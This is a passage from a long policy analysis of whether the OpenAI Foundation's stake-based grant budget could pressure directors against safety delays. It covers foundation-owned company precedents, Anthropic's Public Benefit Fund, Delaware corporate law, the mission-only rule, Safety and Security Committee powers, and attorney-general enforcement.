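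Novo Nordisk's share price peaked in the middle of 2024 and then fell as its American rival Eli Lilly won customers for weight-loss drugs. Novo Holdings' assets shrank by 34% in 2025, from 1.06 trillion kroner to 694 billion ($107 billion), according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (2026). In February 2026 Novo Nordisk forecast lower sales, and its shares fell 17% in a day. ABC Color's *La farmacéutica danesa Novo Nordisk pierde un 17 % en bolsa* (2026) put the loss at almost 282 billion kroner, of which Novo Holdings' part was about 79 billion. The Foundation had awarded about 10 billion kroner in grants in 2024, so its paper loss that day equaled nearly eight years of grants at that rate.

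The Novo Nordisk Foundation's income held up much better than its wealth. According to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings’ Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* (2026), Novo Holdings earned €2.8 billion in income and returns in 2025. That was about twice what the Foundation awarded in 2024. Some of it came from dividends, which Novo Nordisk could keep paying because its profit rose slightly in 2025, even as investors lowered their expectations for its future. Novo Holdings' portfolio of 170 other companies also returned 9.2% before currency changes, although a weaker dollar cut that to 2.3%.

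The one-day fall still reduced Novo Holdings' returns, because it led Novo Nordisk to suspend a share buyback programme. But three weeks later the Foundation was expanding, according to the Financial Times' *Novo Nordisk Foundation backs quantum computing and life sciences beyond Denmark* (2026). A longer slump would be a harder test, and the share price fell a further 24% in early 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation appears to have no dividends or other investments to cushion a fall in the value of its OpenAI stake. But it plans to give away only about 0.5% of that stake this year, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 2024 grants came to about 1.4% of Novo Holdings' remaining assets after Novo Nordisk's shares fell.

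The Novo Nordisk Foundation acted before the share price recovered. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, began attending the company's board meetings. Maziar Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive that summer, and the company announced about 9,000 job cuts, a little over 11% of its workforce. In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would step down because they could not agree with the Foundation on how much of the board to replace. They wanted to add some new members while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted a broader change and had enough votes to get it. In November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair.

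The Foundation gave commercial reasons. Sørensen said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. Doustdar soon tried to take over Metsera, a small obesity-drug company that Pfizer had already agreed to buy. BioSpace describes his leadership as much more aggressive than his predecessor's.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a very long horizon, and its grants were in no immediate danger, but it still used its control to make its company compete harder and accepted thousands of job losses. Nothing suggests that it did this to protect its grants, and its articles give it a reason to keep the business strong whatever happens to the grants. The case weakens the assumption that control by a charity makes a company cautious. It is less informative about safety, because medicines regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's drugs are safe enough to sell. At OpenAI, much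 of that judgement falls to the SSC, whose members all sit on the board of the foundation that owns the shares.

### The Hershey Trust

In 1918 Milton Hershey gave most of his chocolate fortune to a trust for a school he had founded for orphaned boys in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The school now takes boys and girls from poor families. By 2002 the trust had about 31% of the Hershey company's shares and 77% of the votes, and those shares made up more than half of the trust's assets. The trustees decided this was too much to have in one company, and in July 2002 they announced that they would look for a buyer.

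The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Employees, residents and former pupils of the school campaigned against the sale, fearing that a new owner would close factories and move jobs away. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, then running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and in early September a judge temporarily blocked it. The trustees received an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, but on 17 September they voted ten to seven to call off the sale. The share price fell back to $65.

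Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, compared Hershey's share price with the price predicted from its usual relationship to the wider market. On this measure, the announcement of the sale raised the price by over 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's. The trust also remained undiversified.

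That estimate leaves out the harm a sale might have done to the town, which was Fisher's main concern. But a state attorney general is supposed to protect a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case were the pupils. The school would have been richer and financially safer after the sale, and most of the people who campaigned against it had interests at stake other than the school's. Pennsylvania's legislature then sided with the town and passed a law that requires trustees in this position to consider the effect on the community before they sell control of a company.

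Unlike Hershey's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation has so far faced outside pressure to diversify, from the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Selling would also be easier for the Foundation, because it can sell its ordinary shares and keep control of the company, whereas Hershey's trustees proposed to sell control along with their shares. The Foundation might still meet resistance from investors or officials who had come to rely on the arrangement, since Hershey's trustees met resistance only after they had announced a plan.

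### Do foundation owners accept lower returns?

The cases of Novo Nordisk and Hershey became well known partly because something went wrong, but Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent decades studying more ordinary ones. Denmark has over a thousand foundations that own businesses, and they control some of its largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Economic theory gives reasons to expect such companies to do badly, since the foundation's board members don't get richer when the company does well and a buyer can't take the company over if it is poorly run.

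The Danish evidence does not support this. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed companies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that these companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. The same research group estimated that a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

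On average, these owners do not seem to accept lower profits to pursue other goals. They appear to take less risk, and Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that they pay their employees better. Some of this may be because founders are more likely to leave a strong company to a foundation than a weak one, so the companies might have lasted longer under any owner.

The finding most relevant to OpenAI comes from Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), which followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies were more profitable when their foundations were more distant from them. The study measured distance by combining several features of each structure, such as whether different people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards. Hansmann and Thomsen think that distance makes a foundation's board see the company much as an outside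 investor would, and judge it by its results.

By that measure the OpenAI Foundation is very close to the company, with which it shares nine of its eleven directors. The Danish results suggest that a more independent Foundation might press harder for profit, unless its directors had a separate duty to put safety first. Critics of the overlap usually assume that a more independent Foundation would be more careful.

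The research also gives some reason to expect patience. A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, so a year's delay uses up a tenth of its time. A foundation that plans to hold its shares for decades loses much less from a delay, unless the company permanently falls behind its rivals. Novo Nordisk had fallen behind, and its foundation lost patience within about a year.

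### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Shortly before filing its public listing documents, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, announced on 18 October 2026 a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund may give to nonprofits, distribute money directly to particular groups of people, or help workers affected by AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. In late October, the plan still needed stockholders' approval and Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

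Anthropic's listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to SmartAsset. At that price the first 5% is worth about $75 billion, three times the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund would gain from a rising share price, and the extra shares would strengthen that incentive. If the baseline is $1.5 trillion, the fund's 5% would be worth about $112 billion just below a valuation of $2.25 trillion. Above that threshold, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth about $157 billion. A delay that kept the valuation just under the threshold could therefore postpone a gain of about $45 billion.

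The OpenAI Foundation's warrant creates a similar incentive, but its tenfold threshold is much further off. Anthropic would reach its first step in a little over two years if its value grew by 20% a year. The board could soften the effect, because it decides whether to hand over the extra shares. The steps resemble the growing share awards that companies give executives to make them care about the share price. Anthropic has contrasted the fund with those awards, saying it is "directing that equity to the public benefit", according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*.

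The fund would have no control over the company. Anthropic would own the fund outright, and the fund's shares would carry no votes, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" in its *Form S-1* (2026), the main document for the listing, and the trust's special share gives them no claim on profits. The trustees would therefore not run the fund unless Anthropic later appointed them to do so.

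The separation is only partial. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Shareholders elect another three, and the company's seven founders have 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust has limited ability to hold the company to account on safety.

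The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares. They hold about 1.7 billion, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the listing price of $83 these were worth about $141 billion, so the promise covers roughly $113 billion. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the founders have made large charitable pledges and have a strong say over the company. A founder who wanted to resist a delay could point to the good the money would do. However, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that decisions made for its mission "may negatively impact the value" of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

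Anthropic's promises also weaken the argument that a delay at OpenAI would deprive the public of grants. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will serve public purposes, counting the fund, the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 22% of OpenAI. If a delay shifted $10 billion of value from OpenAI to Anthropic, the Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion and the causes Anthropic has promised to support would gain about $2 billion. Something similar happened when Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly, whose largest shareholder is also a charity, the Lilly Endowment.

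The two sums would not go to the same people, though. Anthropic has not promised to fund research on Alzheimer's disease, and its founders could take decades to give their shares away. Value that moved to Google or a Chinese laboratory would not bring a comparable gift. But a director who counts every dollar OpenAI loses to rivals as a loss to charity overstates the loss.

### Ways to loosen the tie

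The simplest way for the OpenAI Foundation to make its grants less dependent on the share price is to diversify early, as Hershey's trustees tried to do. But it would miss any later growth in the shares it sold. If it had sold $25 billion of shares at the March 2026 price, and the March and November valuations are comparable, it would have given up about $11 billion of gains by November, though it would have had the cash for its whole pledge. Directors who expect OpenAI to keep growing quickly are the least willing to sell and the most likely to think a delay expensive.

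A smaller step would be a ring-fenced endowment, a separate pool of money that the Foundation could use only for grants. An endowment of $20 billion that earned 5% a year after inflation could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, which matches the Foundation's present target. At the November valuation, the Foundation would need to sell about 7% of its shares to fund this. The sale would still be nearly three times the size of OpenAI's August tender offer, so the Foundation would probably have to build the endowment over several years or wait for a listing. It also could not move the money to an emergency outside the endowment's terms. The endowment would protect only the present level of giving, not larger programmes later.

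Separating the boards would change who makes the decisions, but the Foundation's money would still depend on OpenAI's shares. A mild version would have fewer people sit on both boards, as Delaware's attorney general has already required for two directors. Going by Hansmann and Thomsen's results, this could strengthen the Foundation's interest in profit. The company would also lose directors who know both organisations well, and the SSC would depend more on what the company chose to tell it.

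A more thorough version would split the charity in two. One body would keep the power to appoint directors and stop releases, with a fixed budget and no ordinary shares. The other would own the shares and make the grants. Eyes on OpenAI asked for something similar. The people deciding on a delay would then have no grants to lose, but the grant-making body would become an ordinary investor with about 22% of the company and a sympathetic cause. It could publicly object to every delay on behalf of patients, and it would have no responsibility for safety. The attorneys general would probably also have to agree to the split.

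The Foundation could pledge a percentage of its assets each year instead of a sum in dollars. Universities often do this with their endowments, averaging the value over several years to smooth the payments. If the Foundation paid out 1% of its stake's average value over three years, a stake worth $190 billion would fund $1.9 billion in grants a year. A 9% fall in the latest year would lower the average by 3% and the grants by about $57 million. Grants would fall by the full 9% only if the price stayed down for three years.

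If a foundation pledged a percentage rather than a fixed sum, its target would fall with the share price, so directors who approved a delay would not face the embarrassment of missing it. Recipients would carry the risk instead. A research institute could not easily hire people for five years on the promise of a percentage, and it would have more reason than one with a fixed grant to follow the share price and to mind a delay.

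## What directors may lawfully weigh

The rules for OpenAI's directors depend on which board they are acting for and whether the decision concerns safety. The boards have mostly the same members, so a director could properly ask in one meeting how much grant money a delay would cost, but break the rules by asking in the next.

The rules on what directors may weigh come from Delaware corporation law, the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter), and agreements with two attorneys general in October 2025. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), and Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements, and those on safety are nearly identical in both.

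### The ordinary duty to balance

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not set the weight of each. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

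Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, used Twitter's sale to illustrate the difference this makes in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to own the site, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's directors could have weighed their doubts about him against the price.

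OpenAI's directors may lawfully consider the grants in ordinary business decisions. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its financial interests are among those the directors must balance. A director deciding when to list the shares, or what to charge for ChatGPT, may openly consider what the Foundation would gain, but may also give that gain very little weight.

If directors only had to balance competing interests, a safety delay would have little protection from commercial pressure. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the Mission unless the company's certificate changed the default. The attorneys general obtained such a change, but only for safety and security.

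### The mission-only rule

The provision, described in clause 8 of the California memorandum, allows the company's directors to consider only the Mission on safety and security issues. They must disregard stockholders' financial ("pecuniary") interests and "any other interest". The newsletter Obsolete obtained the company's certificate on the day of the deal and confirmed that it contained some of the promised protections.

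The legal basis for the mission-only rule is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages a company except where the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Section 365 requires directors to balance three things, but the rule leaves them with only one, the public benefit, which at OpenAI is the Mission.

An investor might argue that a certificate cannot remove a duty that section 365 imposes on every PBC. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) allows this kind of limit, and that investors could read the certificate before they bought. No court is publicly reported to have ruled on the question.

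The mission-only rule is fairly hard to remove. It is in the certificate's article on public benefit, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission, but this requirement does not clearly cover an amendment that weakened the rule and kept the mission. Such an amendment would still breach the memorandum, but the attorney general might learn of it only afterwards. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendments to the certificate.

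### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The mission-only rule limits the reasons directors may act on, and the SSC has the power to act. Under the memorandum, it oversees safety in "model development and deployment" throughout OpenAI and can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when a model falls within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

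The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On its face, this means a risky release needs the committee's consent. The details are in that contract and in a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and OpenAI has published neither.

The committee's power over releases is clearer than its power over training. Halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum mentions. The approval right might also let the committee stop a training run or a dangerous test, depending on the unpublished contract. The difference matters for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where there was no release to stop.

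The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The members may have to rely on the company's own analysis of its models. They can partly compensate by withholding approval until they get the information they want.

### Two readings of the rule

A lost grant could be seen as a loss to a stockholder or to humanity. The mission-only rule requires directors to leave the grants out of a safety decision if it is read strictly, but lets them count the grants if it is read broadly.

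The strict reading relies on the word "stockholders". The Foundation holds the same type of stock as Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, and a delay would reduce its grants by reducing the value of that stock. The rule has no exception for a charitable stockholder. The drafters almost certainly knew that the Foundation was a stockholder, because the same memorandum sets out the powers attached to its special shares.

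A director would have difficulty defending a decision by saying that he was thinking of patients and not of the Foundation's wealth, because of the words "any other interest" in the mission-only rule. In an ordinary decision, patients might count as people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The rule removes that category along with stockholders' returns, so patients matter only as part of the humanity that AGI should benefit.

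The broad reading relies on that remaining connection. The Mission describes a result, AGI that benefits all of humanity, and does not limit how OpenAI brings it about. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit's stake would help it support programmes spreading the benefits of AI, "consistent with the Nonprofit's mission". Even Not For Private Gain says the Foundation's grant areas are in line with the Mission. The nonprofit's founding certificate also rules out private gain, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* notes. A supporter of the broad reading could therefore say that "pecuniary interests" means investors' wish to get richer, which the Foundation does not share.

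Changes in how OpenAI describes its purpose also support the broad reading. The nonprofit's tax filings used to describe a mission of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The newer version mentions neither safety nor financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, said in Fortune (2026) that he saw the change as evidence that the company was giving up safety to increase its profits. Omitting safety makes it easier to treat a cure and a safeguard as benefits of the same kind.

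However, the memorandum defines the Mission by the nonprofit's certificate, not its tax forms. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

The strict reading is stronger, mainly because the broad one would leave the rule with very little effect. Suppose a delay would reduce OpenAI's value by $10 billion. The Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion and the other shareholders $7.8 billion. Under the broad reading, a director would have to ignore the $7.8 billion but could count the $2.2 billion. Since all the shares rise and fall together, the director would have a financial reason to oppose every delay that worried investors, and a stronger one the more investors stood to lose.

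Delaware Attorney General Jennings wanted the safety mission to have priority, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", and listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as a separate aim. Bonta's statement (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025) also mentions the proper use of charitable assets and the priority of safety as two separate gains. Neither statement settles what the rule means, but both suggest that the offices saw the Foundation's wealth and the safety of OpenAI's models as different subjects.

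The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that the memorandum requires the company to publish, gives the broad reading some support because it recognises that OpenAI will need substantial resources to carry out the Mission. But it also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could destroy much of the value of OpenAI's shares. If the Mission can require such a sacrifice, the size of the Foundation's grant budget cannot reliably measure how well OpenAI is serving it. However, the promise isn't in the company's certificate, so Not For Private Gain does not treat it as legally binding on the company.

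### What directors may still say about patients

Under the strict reading, directors may still discuss patients. If a new model would help researchers design drugs, withholding it would delay a benefit that comes from AI itself, and directors may weigh that benefit against the risk. They may also consider whether a rival would release a more dangerous model while OpenAI waited. The strict reading excludes only the argument that a delay would lower the share price and leave the Foundation with less to give.

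A director who honestly favors release can lawfully argue for it, but must explain what the model would do for people and how likely it is to harm them. That is harder than pointing to the Foundation's losses, because colleagues can check these claims against what is known about the model.

A financial crisis would be the hardest case for the strict reading. If a long delay threatened to bankrupt OpenAI, a director could argue that the Mission would suffer because a less careful company would take the lead, or because the SSC would have nothing left to oversee. A court might well accept this as an argument about the Mission. The argument would be much less persuasive if the delay only made some grants smaller.

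Even under the broad reading, a director who counted the lost grants would also have to count the harm that the delay would prevent.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Neither agreement defines a "safety and security issue", but the mission-only rule covers "all actions and decisions" of SSC members acting in that role, so anything the committee takes up should qualify. It is less clear who decides what goes to the committee. The company's managers know about a problem first, and they could treat it as an engineering matter. OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

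Commercial decisions can also shape a safety decision before anyone recognises it as one. Suppose the company's board approves a plan in March to launch a model in October, partly because the launch should raise the share price before a stock-market listing. The directors could lawfully consider the Foundation's gains then, because the plan looks like ordinary business. If the SSC finds a problem in September, it must ignore the cost of missing the date. But by then the company may have signed up customers and given the safety team too little time, which would make it harder to ask for a delay.

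The same difficulty applies to budgets for safety research and to lobbying on AI laws. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where investors and the public may want different things. Some delays also have mixed reasons. If engineers want two more weeks to fix faults that are partly security flaws, a director could describe the decision as being about safety or product quality, and that description would determine whether the director could weigh the grants.

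### When directors act for the Foundation

The mission-only rule is part of the company's certificate, so it binds the company's directors. Under clause 5 of the memorandum, Foundation directors must support and further the Mission and show the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires. The clause does not forbid them from considering money.

Charity law requires the Foundation's directors to consider OpenAI's share price. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The Foundation's directors would be careless to ignore the price when deciding whether to sell OpenAI shares, borrow against them or announce new grants.

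| Who is deciding | Example | What they must consider | Whether lost grants can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's board, on ordinary business | When to list the shares | Stockholders, people affected and the Mission | Yes |
| The company's board, on safety | Whether to keep training a risky model | Only the Mission | Probably not |
| The SSC | Whether to approve a release | The Mission, probably under the same strict limit | Probably not |
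| The Foundation's board | Whether to sell shares or replace a company director | The Mission, with loyalty and care | Yes |

The rules for the SSC are less clear than they should be. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company, so its certificate does not obviously bind them. Clause 8 mentions decisions by the SSC's members, and the attorneys general presumably meant the limit to apply to them. But the clause puts the obligation on "the PBC Board", so a lawyer could argue that it governs only how the company's board responds to the committee.

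If that argument succeeded, the two directors with no duties to investors would be free to weigh the grants, while their colleagues with seats on both boards would not. A court would probably avoid such a strange result. A matching rule in the Foundation's governing documents would remove the doubt, unless the unpublished 2024 resolution already contains one.

The Foundation's power over appointments gives the grants more room to influence the company. Its board chooses the company's directors and can replace one who favours caution with one who favours speed. The mission-only rule would not stop the board from considering the grants when it did so. California must receive advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority, but replacing a committee member may not count as one. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation appointed or kept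 directors who undermined the Mission.

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a director who sits on two companies' boards owes full duties to both. The memorandum therefore requires yearly training for directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give the training together. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, who could tell directors when the two bodies' interests conflict.

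### Proving what directors considered

The mission-only rule concerns directors' reasons, so a breach may leave no evidence. If two directors voted for the same release, one because the model seemed safe and the other because a delay would hurt the share price, only the second would have broken the rule.

The memorandum doesn't require the SSC to write down its reasons or publish its decisions. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require a record, made at the time, showing that the committee had considered only the Mission. It singled out releases as an important case.

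Ordinary minutes may help a little in showing what directors weighed. Stockholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its board records if they have a proper purpose. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, which has no stockholders, so the committee's minutes are harder to obtain, though an attorney general could demand them.

Written reasons would also protect directors. If the minutes recorded a careful discussion of what a model could do and how it might fail, a director accused of protecting the Foundation's wealth could show them to a court. Minutes that included an estimate of the lost grants would be evidence against the board.

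### What the attorneys general can see and do

Under the memorandum, California's attorney general receives several kinds of information:

- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the Mission.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense.
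- The office gets a copy of the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right, and of any important amendments.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the Mission.

OpenAI does not have to report a particular delay, a split vote in the SSC or a request the company resisted. The attorney general would have to ask about them at a meeting or use the office's investigative powers.

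If California thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement, it can sue in San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. California gave its approval on the basis that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights.

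The attorneys general can also use their older powers over charities, which do not depend on the memorandum, to sue the Foundation's directors for failing in their duties to the Mission. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this lets them keep enforcing the deal. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle act if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. They would need evidence of those reasons, though, and courts rarely overrule directors who have studied a risk and reached a defensible view.

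California sued on 16 November 2026 under different laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants over the Hugging Face attack, and relies on state law against unfair competition and public nuisance. Under those laws the state can base its case on what OpenAI did and told the public, without having to prove what any director was thinking.

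Bonta's wider accusation is close to the conduct that the mission-only rule forbids. He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the state won, OpenAI's haste could reduce the value of the Foundation's shares, so even a director who cared only about the grants would have a reason to be careful.

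The lawsuit also raises doubts about how much the regular meetings reveal. Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported a company spokesperson's statement that OpenAI looked forward to providing information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then handed over mainly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, an office entitled to quarterly meetings and timely information still could not find out what it wanted to know.

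### Who else could sue

Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, but while the company is private, section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation. Microsoft and the Foundation could each meet that test alone. After a stock-market listing, shares worth $2 million would be enough.

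A listing would therefore make it much easier to sue over a delay. The most likely plaintiffs would be investors who thought OpenAI had been too cautious. Directors would have a strong defence, because the mission-only rule forbids them to consider those investors' losses when they decide on safety. The rule frees directors who want a delay from the usual fear that stockholders will sue them for neglecting the share price.

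Members of the public have no similar right. Under section 365, a director owes no duty to people merely because they would benefit from the company's public purpose. The balancing duty would not let a patient hoping for a cure sue over a delay, or a person who feared a dangerous model sue to demand one.

Outsiders can still ask an attorney general to act. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general to investigate and to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. The state can also choose to let an outsider sue in its name.

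Musk sued as a co-founder and early donor. A judge dismissed his suit in May 2026 after the jury found that he had filed too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so the case did not settle whether the restructuring had betrayed the Mission. The Foundation could go to court if the company ignored the SSC's approval right, but most of its directors would be suing a company they also run.

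### The November 2025 assessment and OpenAI's position

Not For Private Gain called the finished deal "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. After comparing eight features of the two, the group gave most credit to the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to stop a release. It also welcomed the continuing oversight by the attorneys general and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

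The group measured the losses against the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. Under that structure, the charitable mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit had the right to govern AGI once OpenAI developed it. The new structure puts the mission first only on safety and security. The group also doubted that directors with two sets of duties could keep them apart, however honest they were. If most of them were loyal chiefly to the company, it wrote, the Foundation's power to appoint directors would be "effectively meaningless".

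It proposed five signs to watch over the following year. OpenAI has since appointed a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive and no known staff working for the SSC, and the documents defining the committee's powers were still private. OpenAI had not explained how directors handle their two roles.

Robert Weissman, who leads the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony that the SSC had twice asked for a delay is some evidence that the nonprofit has done so.

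OpenAI describes the structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It argues that putting mostly the same people on both boards avoids fragmented decisions and lets the Mission and commercial success "advance together". That may be true of most decisions, but the mission-only rule matters when the Mission and commercial success conflict, and OpenAI's description does not cover what directors should do then.

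Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the oversight that the attorneys general had kept with the Foundation. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe all of the Foundation's duties.

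OpenAI has not publicly said whether directors may consider lost grants when making a safety decision. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in its first annual report on the Mission what it treats as "safety and security", and suggested that it publish the relevant wording from its contract with the Foundation.

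## Whether the argument has been used: the restructuring and the 2026 pauses

Since December 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly cited the money its charity would have, each time to defend its corporate structure. In the summer and autumn of 2026 it paused some of its most advanced work for safety reasons. Its directors, and anyone else who opposed the pauses, could have publicly cited the charity's wealth as an argument against them.

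### What OpenAI defended with the charity's wealth

OpenAI first used the argument to defend its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares and lose its say over which models OpenAI released. OpenAI said in December 2024 that the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. None of its later statements came so close to offering grants in place of safety oversight, although nobody was then discussing a delay to a particular model. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general.

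Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan, under which the nonprofit would keep control and also own shares. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that wanted California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit could become the best-resourced charity in history, and that its funding would be "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". If so, a delay that lowered revenue would also reduce the nonprofit's giving. They made this point to explain why the nonprofit should keep control of the company.

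The lawyers' case for the restructuring rested mostly on competition. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and many potential investors had declined to put money into a company that capped their returns. If OpenAI could not raise as much as ordinary companies, the lawyers argued, rivals with no charitable mission would overtake it. A director could use the same reasoning against a delay, and it would work better than an appeal to the grants. The mission-only rule probably lets directors consider who develops AGI but not the Foundation's losses, so a director who opposes a delay may never need to mention the grants.

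The lawyers also rejected the petition's claim that employees had backed Altman after his dismissal in 2023 to protect their financial stakes in OpenAI. They called it "outrageous" and said it had "zero support". OpenAI would probably respond similarly to a claim that its directors had released a model to protect the grants.

In October 2025, defending the finished deal, Taylor linked the Foundation's giving to the company's success and wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He did not mention delays, but that phrase gives the Foundation a reason to welcome some of them. If the grants for AI resilience need to come before AGI, a pause that delays AGI by a month also gives the Foundation another month to spend the money.

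### What directors said at the Musk trial

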